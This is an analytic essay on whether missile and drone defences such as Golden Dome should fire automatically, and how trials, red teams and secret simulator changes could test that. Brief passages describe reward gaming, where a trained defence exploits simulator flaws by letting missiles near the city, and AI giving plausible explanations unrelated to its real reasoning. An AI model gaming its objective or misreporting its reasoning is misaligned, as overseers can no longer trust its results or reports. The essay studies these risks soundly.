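Models do much worse on work without a clear right answer. Epoch AI, a research group, tested them on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October the two leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

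Checking probably explains much of this contrast. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a good idea each time it tries. If it can test every idea quickly and reliably, it can make 500 attempts and keep the one that works, and its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Without a test, the model has to pick one idea untested, and the chance that it is good is still 1%. Settling for a first attempt then makes some sense, because the model has no way to compare it with a second. The test also has to be accurate. If it passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones, only about one in six of the ideas that pass will be good.

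A proof checker rarely accepts a bad proof, and the rules of a board game always determine who won. Such tests also help during training, because they show which attempts to reinforce. Nobody can check a research plan that quickly, and experts may still disagree about it a year later. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather background and use several tools, so ease of checking may not be the whole explanation.

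During an attack, the speed of a test matters as much as its accuracy. Running 500 tests takes five seconds if each takes a hundredth of a second, but 83 minutes if each takes ten seconds. Defensive problems differ widely in the tests they allow.

| Problem during an attack | Available test | Scope for machine invention |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting radars and launchers after a hit | Send a message and see if it arrives | Large |
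| Reassigning interceptors after losing a launcher | Fast simulation with known ranges and speeds | Large |
| Meeting a missile that swerves in a new way | Simulation, if the first few misses revealed how it moves | Moderate |
| Telling warheads from a new kind of decoy | Often none until something hits the ground | Small |
| Bluffing the attacker | Only the attacker's reaction | Small in a short attack, larger in a long one |
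| Working out what the attacker wants | Perhaps none, even afterwards | Very small |

The first two problems are good candidates for full automation even if nobody has foreseen the damage. A program could try thousands of ways to route messages around a destroyed relay in less time than an operator would need to find the right diagram. For the problems at the bottom of the table, people cannot test their ideas either, so machines' weakness there does not by itself mean that people would do better.

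A program that is better at finding new options is also more likely to find and exploit flaws in its test. Dharna and colleagues describe how a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might push everything under the furniture. If the simulator ignores falling debris, a defence trained to maximise interceptions might wait until missiles are over the city, where they are easiest to hit.

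### Good plans that nobody can follow

Apparently nobody understood most of the proofs OpenAI released in October. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most or all of the papers were hard to read even for experts. Mathematicians could still accept many of the results because a program had checked each step. A commander may receive a plan that is just as hard to follow, with no program to check it and perhaps ten minutes to decide.

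Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect commanders with good AI to be in this position routinely. They argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, because the program finds it by methods unrelated to military habit. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the program can give a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached the plan. Commanders who hesitate lose time, and a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis found that leaders hesitated over AI advice. But Hill and Blair's argument rests mainly on board games, video games and one Civil War campaign, and many good ideas are simple once someone has had them, including the dry run, which any sailor could have understood.

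Hill and Blair take their remedy from artillery, where crews fire only when two independent calculations of the aim agree. They propose having several separately built AI systems work on the same problem. The commander could trust a plan the systems agree on, even without understanding the reasoning behind it, and people would investigate any disagreement.

In a fully automatic defence, nobody has to understand the plan, so nobody hesitates. But nobody can look into a disagreement during the attack either, so the owners have to decide beforehand how the system will handle one. It might follow the majority or fall back on a rehearsed response.

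Both rules tend to discard new ideas. Suppose each of three independent systems has a 20% chance of finding an unusual plan that works. The chance that at least one finds it is 49%, but the chance that at least two do is about 10%, and the chance that all three do is less than 1%. Requiring agreement is useful for catching arithmetic errors in a routine fire mission, but it is a poor test of original plans. The systems could instead test one another's proposals, since a plan is often easier to check than to find. This would work well for rerouting messages but badly for a bluff. If all three systems had learned from the same simulator, they would also all miss the same flaw in it.

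Sherman expected Grant's plan at Vicksburg to fail, but he went along with it because he knew and trusted Grant. Owners can trust an automatic defence in this way only for the sorts of decision it has already made many times, which excludes improvised responses. They must therefore decide in peacetime how far it may depart from what they have rehearsed. A defence limited to rehearsed responses will never try a dry run, but one allowed to do anything that scores well may fire its last interceptors on a plan that works only in the simulator.

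## How the three assumptions could be tested

The owners of a defence can learn in peacetime whether its plans work outside its own simulator, but only if they let someone who is trying to win attack it. Parnas thought nobody could test a missile shield realistically before its first battle, and for nuclear attack he is still largely right. Drone and cruise-missile raids are much easier to imitate, and trials could settle a good deal about defending against them if everyone agrees beforehand which results would count against the assumptions.

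Each trial needs to compare at least three defences that use the same sensors, interceptors and software against the same attackers. The first is fully automatic. The second is staffed, with a crew in the loop that approves every engagement. The third is mixed, with a crew on the loop that can stop or redirect the software. The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment did not compare these arrangements.

### Claims that a trial could refute

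Designers can easily protect the anticipation assumption from refutation by claiming after a defeat that they had anticipated that kind of attack. To prevent this, they should give an outsider their list of anticipated attacks before the trials begin, with the planned response to each and the share of raids they expect to stop. Suppose they expect to stop 80% of raids by low-flying drones but stop only 20% when the drones follow a river. The list then had no workable response to that attack, even though it included low-flying drones.

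A trial of the calculation assumption has to vary the time available to decide, because an automatic defence may do better than a crew with ten seconds and worse than a crew with ten minutes. An average over both would hide this difference.

The novelty assumption is harder to isolate, because a crew differs from a machine in many ways besides improvising. Adding a fourth defence solves most of this problem. It is another mixed defence with an equally good crew, but this crew may use only the responses on the deposited list. Both crews can watch the radar, phone a neighbouring base and overrule the software, so the difference between their results on unlisted attacks shows how much improvisation helps.

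| Assumption | Claim to test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Skilled attackers with the enemy's means cannot find an unlisted attack that matters | They find one that usually beats the automatic defence and does much less harm to the mixed one |
| Calculation | On listed attacks, the automatic defence stops more than crews who have the same software | The staffed or mixed defence stops as many or more |
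| Novelty | Crews who may improvise do hardly better than crews who may not | The improvising crews stop clearly more unlisted attacks |

### What 299 successes show

Suppose a defence fails in 1% of raids. Its chance of surviving *n* raids in a row is 0.99ⁿ, and for 299 raids that is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%

A defence with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so 299 clean trials support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials support a rate below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the defence fails once, it needs 473 trials in total to support a failure rate below 1%.

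This arithmetic is valid only if the trials are independent. If the software always responds the same way to the same raid, running one scripted raid 299 times amounts to a single trial.

It also requires future attacks to come from the same mix as the tests. Suppose one kind of attack always beats the defence but makes up one in 1,000 of the attacks the testers draw from. There is a 74% chance that none of 299 trials will include it. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for their mix. But an enemy who discovered that attack would use it every time, and the defence would always fail. If the attack is not in the mix, no number of trials will reveal it.

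The statistics are more useful where nobody is choosing the hard cases. Airline pilots do not look for routes that confuse an air defence, so recorded air traffic is a fair sample of future traffic. Patriot faced 41,000 flights in 2003. To support a rate below one mistaken shootdown in that many flights, an automatic defence would need to handle about 123,000 flights without one. A simulator can run that many, but the test would not cover a drone that hides behind an airliner.

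### Scripted trials

Testing normally starts with scripted trials, in which the organisers fix the target, its path and roughly when it will arrive. These trials are good for finding ordinary faults and measuring how often an interceptor hits a known missile, but they cannot show how the defence responds when an enemy does something the organisers did not plan for.

The American interceptors based in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles hit their targets in just over half of about 20 tests between 1999 and 2023. Critics, including Philip Coyle, a former director of the Pentagon's testing office, complained that the organisers had scripted the tests for success. In several early tests, the target carried a beacon that helped the defence to track it. Some of this had practical reasons, since the beacon stood in for a radar that the programme had not yet built, and firing missiles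 over the Pacific requires a safety plan.

Because the tests are scripted, failures are more informative than successes. An interceptor that misses under favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a war, whereas a hit shows only that the equipment can work. Even 20 hits out of 20 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. One test in 2017 cost $244 million, so 299 tests at that price would cost about $73 billion.

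Golden Dome had held its first two large tests by the summer of 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest ranges yet. Officials did not say whether anyone playing the enemy was free to surprise the defence. Working links are necessary, but a link can work correctly and still send a launcher the wrong target.

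Gibson added that his office wants "to learn where failure is", which is the right aim for the larger tests planned over the following year. Those tests need money that Congress had not yet approved in August, and examiners who do not answer to the programme. Albon (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that the defense secretary cut the Pentagon's independent testing office partly because it planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests. If those sources are right, the programme's worst risk is that it will evaluate its own tests.

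### Changes kept secret from the developers

The next step is to keep the simulator but change something in it without telling the developers, as the SAIL-ON evaluators did with Monopoly. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to do this with a simulated air strike. In the scenario, an AI agent flies a jet to destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. After some ordinary battles, the evaluators lengthen the launchers' range. The agent does not notice the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the launchers destroy.

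Chadwick and colleagues sorted such changes into SAIL-ON's eight levels of novelty. Most of the real surprises in earlier sections also fit these levels, though some would fit more than one.

| Level | Change in the simulated strike | Comparable real surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A town or embassy stands near the target | A cardboard box hides two Marines |
| Agents | The launchers' missiles fly farther | Russia's attack drones get jet engines |
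| Actions | A launcher starts to move, or is a decoy | Iskanders swerve near the end |
| Relations | A sensor breaks and sends nothing | Ukraine's drones take off beside Russian air bases |
| Interactions | A compromised sensor sends false data | Hamas disables the cameras, so nobody can direct the guns |
| Rules | Everyone's weapons fire after a delay | – |
| Goals | The launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store | Drones over Langley have no known purpose |
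| Events | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission | Sunlight on clouds looks like a missile launch |

The boundaries between the levels are loose. An event is supposed to be something that nobody caused on purpose, but the arrival of an enemy fighter counts as one even though somebody presumably sent it. This does little harm if testers use the levels as a checklist to make sure that their changes don't all concern the same thing, such as missile range.

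Within each level, the evaluators can vary the difficulty. For missile range, Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing values from bell curves centred on 50, 55 and 60 kilometres for easy, medium and hard changes. These curves overlap, so a missile drawn from the medium curve will outrange one drawn from the hard curve about one time in ten. The evaluators should therefore record the missile range each defence actually faced.

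The tests would measure how often the agent detects a change, how many battles it needs to do so, and how well it performs afterwards. An agent scores 1 if it destroys the store without losing an aircraft, 0.5 if it safely gives up, and 0 if it loses an aircraft. A defence cannot use this scale unchanged, because it has no safe way to give up once missiles are on their way. Damage to the places it protects is a better measure.

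Such trials take little work once the simulator exists, since they mostly require people to invent changes and keep them secret. Each change can be used only once, because the developers can add it to the list after the results come out. Leaks spoil the trial, as does a simulator that cannot represent the interesting changes. The method's main limit is that evaluators choose changes that seem varied and fair, whereas an enemy wants the one that does the most damage.

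### Free play, and what happened in 2002

A red team is a group of people or programs that play the enemy to find a system's weaknesses. In free play, it chooses its own attacks. DARPA's eight Marines needed only a day to beat a simple detector, but a red team testing a large defence would need months, a copy of the software and a bonus for every success. The bonus should come from someone whose career does not depend on the defence.

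A single working attack would refute the strict anticipation assumption. If the red team finds none, that shows only that this team could not beat the defence with the time and money it had. Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 working attacks and the other finds 10, including four that the first team also found. The second team found a third of the first team's attacks, so it probably found about a third of all working attacks, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. If both teams have the same training, they will tend to find the same attacks, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

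Millennium Challenge 2002 shows what free play can discover and how organisers can lose that benefit. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. The $250 million exercise set an American force, Blue, against Red, the side of a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander. People ran both sides, so the exercise provides evidence about how to test a defence but little about automation.

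Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, so Van Riper sent sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Blue then sent him a list of demands with a deadline. He concluded that Blue would attack regardless of his response, so he struck first with missiles launched from ships, aircraft and the shore. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes. Other accounts put the number at 16.

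The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk and let the exercise go on. Van Riper set out his objections in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

From the start, Red also could not begin any major attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because Blue did not have enough staff for the night shift. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Air-defence crews had to switch on their radars so that Blue could destroy them, and the garrisons of two islands had to surrender. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

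The missile defence results were unusable. Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 of a new type had arrived a year early. Some of the other interceptors it fired could not have hit a ballistic missile. In his report, Van Riper warned readers to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from Blue's apparent success.

General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing that September and made some good points (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Real troops were taking part, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan also explained that the fleet had been so easy to sink partly because the simulation copied the positions of real ships, which had to train close to the shore, when the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon.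 The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they had been firing at civilian traffic.

Red's victory was therefore partly due to faulty software, and nobody knows how many ships it would have sunk in a real war. Kernan's explanation justifies putting the ships back, since thousands of troops could not sit idle for two weeks, but it does not justify treating the scripted battles that followed as a test. Kernan denied that the organisers had decided the outcome in advance, though he said he wished he hadn't used the term "free play". The command later conceded in its final report that the controllers had constrained Red so much that the ending was scripted.

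A deeper fault was that the plan for analysing the experiment did not include rejection of the new way of fighting among the possible results. Van Riper quotes the plan's definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of that way of fighting. Golden Dome's tests could have the same fault if they are meant only for validation.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, said that a new intelligence process had failed to warn Blue's staff of the strike, although their commander had sensed it coming. A reporter asked whether a commander might see something that a codified staff can't. Cash agreed and added, "Now prove it." One commander's hunch, which did not save his fleet, proves very little, but comparing a mixed defence with an automatic one would test the value of human judgement, as Cash asked.

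In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write that teachers have long used the exercise as an example of how not to run a wargame. Anderson had served on the red team. A better design would have recorded the sinking as the result of the first run, repaired the simulation and started a second run with Red still free to choose its moves. It would also have kept the troops' training separate, so that an early defeat did not leave aircraft idle.

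### Judging a move that nobody expected

The urge to overrule an unwelcome result is old. Japanese umpires cancelled the sinking of carriers in a wargame before the 1942 Battle of Midway, in which Japan lost four carriers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002).

An umpire who rejects a new attack may be right that it would fail. But the rulebook does not cover unexpected moves, so the umpire may also be wrong. In a war game of the battle off Samar, an umpire could have ruled that a pilot without bombs cannot delay a battleship, and the game would then have contained no dry runs. Such mistakes favour the anticipation and novelty assumptions because they remove surprises from the record.

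Organisers now also use AI as a judge. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how consistent such judges are, using 378 actions from nine games about a computer-security incident. In these games a player states the chance that an action will work, the judge sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the judging.

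In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

| Judge | Outcomes that changed on a second run, starting from the rulebook | Outcomes that changed on a second run, judging freely |
|---|---|---|
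| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more of the results than running the same model again, and that difference is uncertain because there were only nine games. The choice of procedure mattered more. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, 24 in the players' favour and 16 against, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. In a test of a defence, the overall interception rate could likewise look accurate even if the judge was wrong about which attacks had worked. Such errors would invalidate a test of the anticipation assumption, because its result can depend on a single attack.

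Random mistakes also make defences look more alike than they are. If a judge wrongly reverses 8% of results, two of its runs will disagree about 15% of the time, which is close to the rate for the free judges in Epstein's experiment. A real gap of ten percentage points between two defences would then appear as about 8.4 points. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were correct.

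The organisers should settle as much as possible with physics, using known ranges, speeds and blast effects. Several judges should rule separately on the rest and give their reasons, without knowing whether the defence is automatic or staffed. If they disagree about an attack that can be tried safely, the organisers should try it. A test with a few drones and a real radar is well worth the expense if it prevents a wrong conclusion about a whole defence.

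### Repeated rounds

Free play gives the attacker time to learn, but in a long war the defender learns too. Testers can therefore run repeated rounds, giving each side a fixed period between them, perhaps a week, to study the last battle and change its methods. They measure how often the best new attack works in each round and how long the defender takes to stop it. Engineers may modify the automatic defence between rounds, but nobody may help it during one.

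The best test of a learning defence is to attack it, retrain it on the attacks that succeed, and repeat this with new attacks. This shows whether training protects the defence against new attacks or only against those it has already seen. Nine rounds of such training did not protect the Go program KataGo against a new attacker. If a defence followed that pattern, its owners should expect the next new attack to work as well as the last.

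A fall in the red team's success rate is encouraging, but the team may be running out of ideas while the defence still has weaknesses. Replacing half of the red team every few rounds would help to show whether this is happening. The exercise needs two skilled staffs for months, which makes it the most expensive kind of simulated trial. Organisers spoil it if they give one side more computing power or preparation than it would have in war, or let the two sides become so familiar that each knows what the other will consider fair.

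### Observation in war

An army can test an automatic defence against a real enemy only in war. If raids come every night, it could record 299 of them in ten months, although both sides' weapons would have changed by then.

The main problem is that commanders do not assign defences at random. If they put automatic turrets around the best-protected power stations, the turrets will look effective whatever they contribute. To avoid this, a commander could toss a coin each evening to decide which turrets fire automatically and which wait for approval, for drones that either arrangement can handle. This is acceptable only while nobody has good reason to think one arrangement is safer, and the trial must stop once the results show that one is clearly better.

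A less risky method is to run the software alongside the crew and record what it would have done. The record shows where the two disagree and whether the software would have fired at a friendly aircraft. Because the software doesn't actually fire, this method can't show how the enemy would have reacted to its shots.

Observing defences in a real war takes little extra effort, but secrecy and propaganda make the data less reliable. For example, the interception rate for ballistic missiles over Ukraine in the autumn of 2026 depends on an outside group's estimate of how many Russia launched. There will also be little data on rare kinds of attack, and there is none on a mass nuclear strike because one has never happened.

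### An illustrative trial

The following numbers are invented to show how large a trial would need to be. In this example, drones and cruise missiles attack a city, and a raid counts as stopped if it hits no protected site.

| Part of the trial | Illustrative plan |
|---|---|
| Defences | Automatic, staffed, mixed, and mixed with a crew confined to the deposited responses |
| Crews | 20 crews of four for each of the three defences with people, 240 people in all |
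| Listed attacks | 400 raids against each defence, some leaving seconds to decide and some leaving minutes |
| Secret changes | 40 changes, five at each level of novelty, each run three times per defence and hidden among the listed raids |
| Free play | Two red teams with 12 weeks each; each designs five attacks on the automatic defence and five on the mixed one |
| Runs of each red-team attack | 20 against each defence, with a different crew every time |
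| Friendly aircraft | 123,000 simulated flights through the automatic defence's area |
| Measures | Share of raids stopped, damage done, time to notice a change, friendly aircraft hit |

Each crew would fight 46 raids, which takes 23 hours if a raid lasts half an hour. The organisers would publish these decision rules before the first raid:

1. **Calculation.** The assumption passes if the automatic defence stops at least four percentage points more of the listed raids than both the staffed and the mixed defence. It fails if either of them stops four points more than the automatic one. If the true rates are around 90% to 95%, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points in 400 raids.
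2. **Anticipation, strict version.** It fails if any attack beats the automatic defence in at least 16 of 20 runs when the designers had predicted four or fewer, or had not listed it.
3. **Anticipation, weaker version.** Half of the runs identify the five attacks that work best against each defence, and the other half provide the score, so that luck in choosing them does not count. The assumption fails if the automatic defence stops at least 20 points fewer of its five worst attacks than the mixed defence stops of its own.
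4. **Novelty.** It fails if crews who may improvise stop at least ten points more of the unlisted attacks than crews who may not. With about 500 such raids for each, chance could account for around six points.
5. **Friendly aircraft.** A single mistaken shootdown sends the automatic defence back to its developers.

Crews differ in skill, so the real margins would be somewhat wider than these. A result between a pass and a fail would require more raids, with new attacks and new crews. The owners would remove the crew only if the calculation assumption passed, the weaker anticipation assumption and the novelty assumption survived, and no friendly aircraft was hit. They would have to repeat the free play after every major change to the software or to the enemy's weapons.

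## What the question means for defence planning now

A trial on that scale would take a year or more, and governments are already ordering the defences it would test. Planners who put off the decision still make one by default, because weapons stay in service for decades. The Navy installed its first Phalanx in 1980, and crews still depend on the system.

### Why planners cannot wait

The Pentagon wants to finish the second stage of Golden Dome by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). If that stage stays in use for about 45 years, as Phalanx has, engineers' choices now about who may fire could still matter around 2080. Programmers can rewrite the software later, but a control room built for two people won't fit twenty. These choices may also affect American forces overseas, which could adopt the same control system,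 according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

Crews take longer to restore than software. Suppose an army has 1,000 air-defence operators, of whom 10% leave each year, and a school that trains 100 replacements a year. It cuts the force to 200, then decides to rebuild it. If the school's output and the leaving rate stay the same, getting back to 900 takes about 20 years. Doubling the school's output would bring the force back to 1,000 in just under six years, but most of those operators would be beginners, and no budget can shorten the ten years it takes to replace an operator with ten years' experience.

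Meanwhile, the enemy can study what the defender is building. *The Digital Maginot Line* (Ferguson, 2019) compares reliance on autonomous weapons to the forts that France built along its eastern border after the First World War. In 1940 German armoured divisions went around the strongest forts, through the Ardennes forest. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Germans avoided the forts because they were strong. But an enemy who reads about a missile shield in 2026 has nine years to prepare a different attack for 2035.

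These delays are a reason to keep crews for now. An army can dismiss a crew next year if the trials go well, but it cannot quickly rebuild one. The delays are a much weaker reason to postpone automatic weapons, because an army can install the weapons and still keep its crews.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An automatic defence stops 95% of listed attacks and 10% of unlisted ones, while a staffed defence stops 70% and 40%. The automatic defence gains 25 percentage points on listed attacks and loses 30 on unlisted ones. If *p* is the share of attacks that are unlisted, the two do equally well when

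25 × (1 − p) = 30 × p, so p = 25/55 ≈ 45%

The automatic defence does better on average if fewer than about 45% of attacks are unlisted. The table also includes a mixed defence, in which a crew supervises the same software and can overrule it. This defence stops 93% of listed attacks and 35% of unlisted ones. It misses some listed attacks because the crew sometimes overrules the software wrongly.

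| Share of attacks that are unlisted | Automatic | Staffed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 93% |
| 20% | 78% | 64% | 81% |
| About 45% | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | 35% |

Without its crew, the mixed defence stops two percentage points more of the listed attacks and 25 points fewer of the unlisted ones, so removing the crew increases the total stopped only if fewer than about 7% of attacks are unlisted. This result depends on the crew having time to act. If attacks are over in a minute and the crew raises the share of unlisted attacks stopped only from 10% to 12%, removing it increases the total as long as fewer than half of all attacks are unlisted.

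If the attacker can choose, *p* depends on how many unlisted attacks he has and how fast the defender's engineers respond. Suppose he attacks on 100 nights, and each new method works until the engineers correct the software. If a correction takes three weeks, each method works for 22 nights, so he needs three new methods to push *p* past 45%. If the engineers correct the software before the next night, each method works for only one night, so he needs 46.

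Averages are also a poor guide when one failure is catastrophic. If ten nuclear warheads are approaching a city, the defence has to stop all of them. When all ten are of listed kinds, the automatic defence has a 60% chance of doing so (0.95¹⁰) and the staffed one about 3%. When two of the ten are unlisted, the chances fall to 0.7% and 0.9%, too low for any government to rely on either defence. The staffed defence is slightly better in this case, even though the unlisted share is far below 45%.

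### Drones against a base

Drones have increasingly flown over American bases without permission, in some cases reportedly in coordinated swarms that stayed for a long time, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). An enemy can modify a small drone in days, so a base should expect many unlisted attacks. But most would do limited damage, engineers can learn from each one, and the average result is a reasonable measure of success.

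A mixed defence against drones suits these conditions best. Automatic guns can cover the last few hundred metres, where a crew would be too slow, while people decide whether the drones are hostile. People should make that decision because a drone over a base in peacetime may belong to a hobbyist, and bullets that miss it could hit someone on the ground.

### Missiles against a city

Software should match interceptors to missiles within each salvo, since a crew would be too slow. But an attack on a city may last all night or continue for weeks, and between salvos people have time to move a battery, hold back ammunition or stop relying on a radar that seems to be showing decoys as missiles. A defence run this way keeps most of the benefit of machine speed. It is automatic for several minutes at a time, but not fully automatic, because people make decisions before the attack is over.

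### Nuclear attack and Golden Dome's first phase

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese missile attack in the foreseeable future. Such a defence would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or their warheads, despite decoys and other countermeasures. If they are right, fully automating the defence would not make it succeed.

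Golden Dome's first phase has a narrower aim. On 17 September 2026, General Guetlein said it would prioritise "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to complete this phase by 2028, mainly by connecting weapons and sensors it already has.

Even limited attacks could be large. Lamb and Grego give sizes for several of them, drawing on a report by supporters of homeland missile defence. The last two columns of this table are based on the illustrative assumption that the defence has a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others.

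| Attack | Warheads | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile launched by accident | 5 to 10 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 60% to 77% |
| Limited coercive strike by Russia or China | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine | About 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100 warheads, the defence would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each, so a "rogue nation attack" could also be near the bottom of the table.

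A decapitation attack makes human control especially difficult because it targets the people who would normally give permission to fire. Those people could authorise automatic fire in advance or delegate the decision to officers elsewhere. The case for automatic fire is fairly strong here if it covers interceptors but not retaliation, because a false alarm would usually just waste an interceptor.

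The argument from speed is strongest for interceptors in orbit, which belong mainly to a later phase. Companies will not begin flight-testing them until 2027, and production depends on whether Guetlein's office finds them feasible. Planners therefore have time to test automatic fire for these weapons before relying on it.

The programme's cost is in dispute. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting President Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein had put his programme at $185 billion over ten years. The estimates average $60 billion and $18.5 billion a year, but they may describe different systems. Guetlein says that outsiders do not understand his design, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the Budget Office on it.

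Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon sought $17.1 billion of Golden Dome's $17.5 billion for 2027 through reconciliation rather than the ordinary defence budget. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets a party with narrow majorities pass budget measures. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that a Republican-led committee thought this reliance threatened the programme's success. On 23 November the White House asked for $5 billion in a stopgap law and warned that production would otherwise stop, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). Congress has until 11 December to pass a stopgap law.

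A tight budget makes smaller crews more attractive, because wages recur every year. It also makes large trials easier to postpone. Cutting crews while postponing trials would be a bad way to save money, because the Pentagon would lose the crews before learning whether it needed them.

### Choices open to planners

Automatic fire is easiest to justify where a ten-second delay would lose the target and a mistake would waste only an interceptor, and hardest near airliners or where nobody knows whether an attack has begun. Planners can limit it to a small area and certain kinds of object. They can also make the permission expire after an hour or 20 shots, so that somebody has to look at the raid before the magazine is empty. But an enemy who learns of the limit may send 20 cheap drones first, so the crew has to be ready to renew the permission quickly.

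Planners also have to decide how much ammunition to keep for a surprise. Let P be the chance of a second wave, V₁ the damage an interceptor would prevent now and V₂ the damage it would prevent later. If it is equally likely to hit either target, the defence should keep it when

P × V₂ > V₁

If there is a 30% chance of a second wave, and its weapons would each do four times as much damage as the one approaching now, saving the interceptor prevents more damage on average than firing it. Software can make this comparison for every shot, but people have to estimate the chance of a second wave and revise that estimate when the enemy does something unexpected.

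More of the same interceptors will not help against an attack they cannot hit. A reserve for attacks that planners did not list needs different equipment, such as guns, aircraft or troops, and a commander free to use it in ways nobody planned. When Winston Churchill flew to Paris in May 1940, after the German breakthrough, he asked the French commander where the strategic reserve was and, by Churchill's account, was told there was none.

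Crews also need practice in making decisions. An army could give them one real raid in 20 to fight by themselves, but with the example's figures this would let through about 12 more of every 1,000 listed attacks. Most practice should therefore be in simulators, with faults and new tactics that the instructors don't reveal in advance. Crews could still command the real defence on nights when the raid is small and a miss would do little harm.

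Career rules matter as much as exercises, since few good officers will stay in a job with no path to promotion. The Pentagon is writing such rules as it sets up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that instructions to the services on robotics career fields are due by 4 December 2026. Those fields could cover people who practise taking over when the software fails, as well as people who build and launch drones.

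Faster software changes shorten the time that each new enemy method works, but they leave less time to find mistakes. The Pentagon has had new guidance on AI-assisted software development since 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Suppose a correction has a 2% chance of disabling every battery that installs it. An army with 20 batteries can install it on all of them at once, or test it on two for a night first. Testing first is better only if a night of the new attack against uncorrected batteries would do less than about 2% of the damage of a night with no defence.

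Installing a software update immediately is often the right response to a serious new attack, provided crews can restore the old version within minutes. A change to what the software may treat as hostile deserves more caution than a change to how it aims, because mistaking an airliner for a threat could kill its passengers.

Responsible Statecraft's opinion piece *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* discusses whether people would have to fight after such a defeat, and with what weapons. It suggests that the Pentagon is unlikely to pay for a second set of equipment that works without networks. It also describes a 2023 F-35 fighter crash in which one electrical fault knocked out the radios, navigation system and pilot's helmet display. A single fault could also disable an air-defence battery that depends on one network for its radar picture, orders and permission to fire.

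A cheaper fallback is to let each battery fight alone, using its own radar. If the link to headquarters fails, two batteries may waste interceptors on the same missile, but they can avoid most of this waste by agreeing beforehand which part of the sky each will cover. If a battery's software also fails, its crew needs manual controls and a short list of what to protect first. Commanders should switch off the network without warning several times a year, because an untested fallback may not work.

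### Lives lost to restraint and to haste

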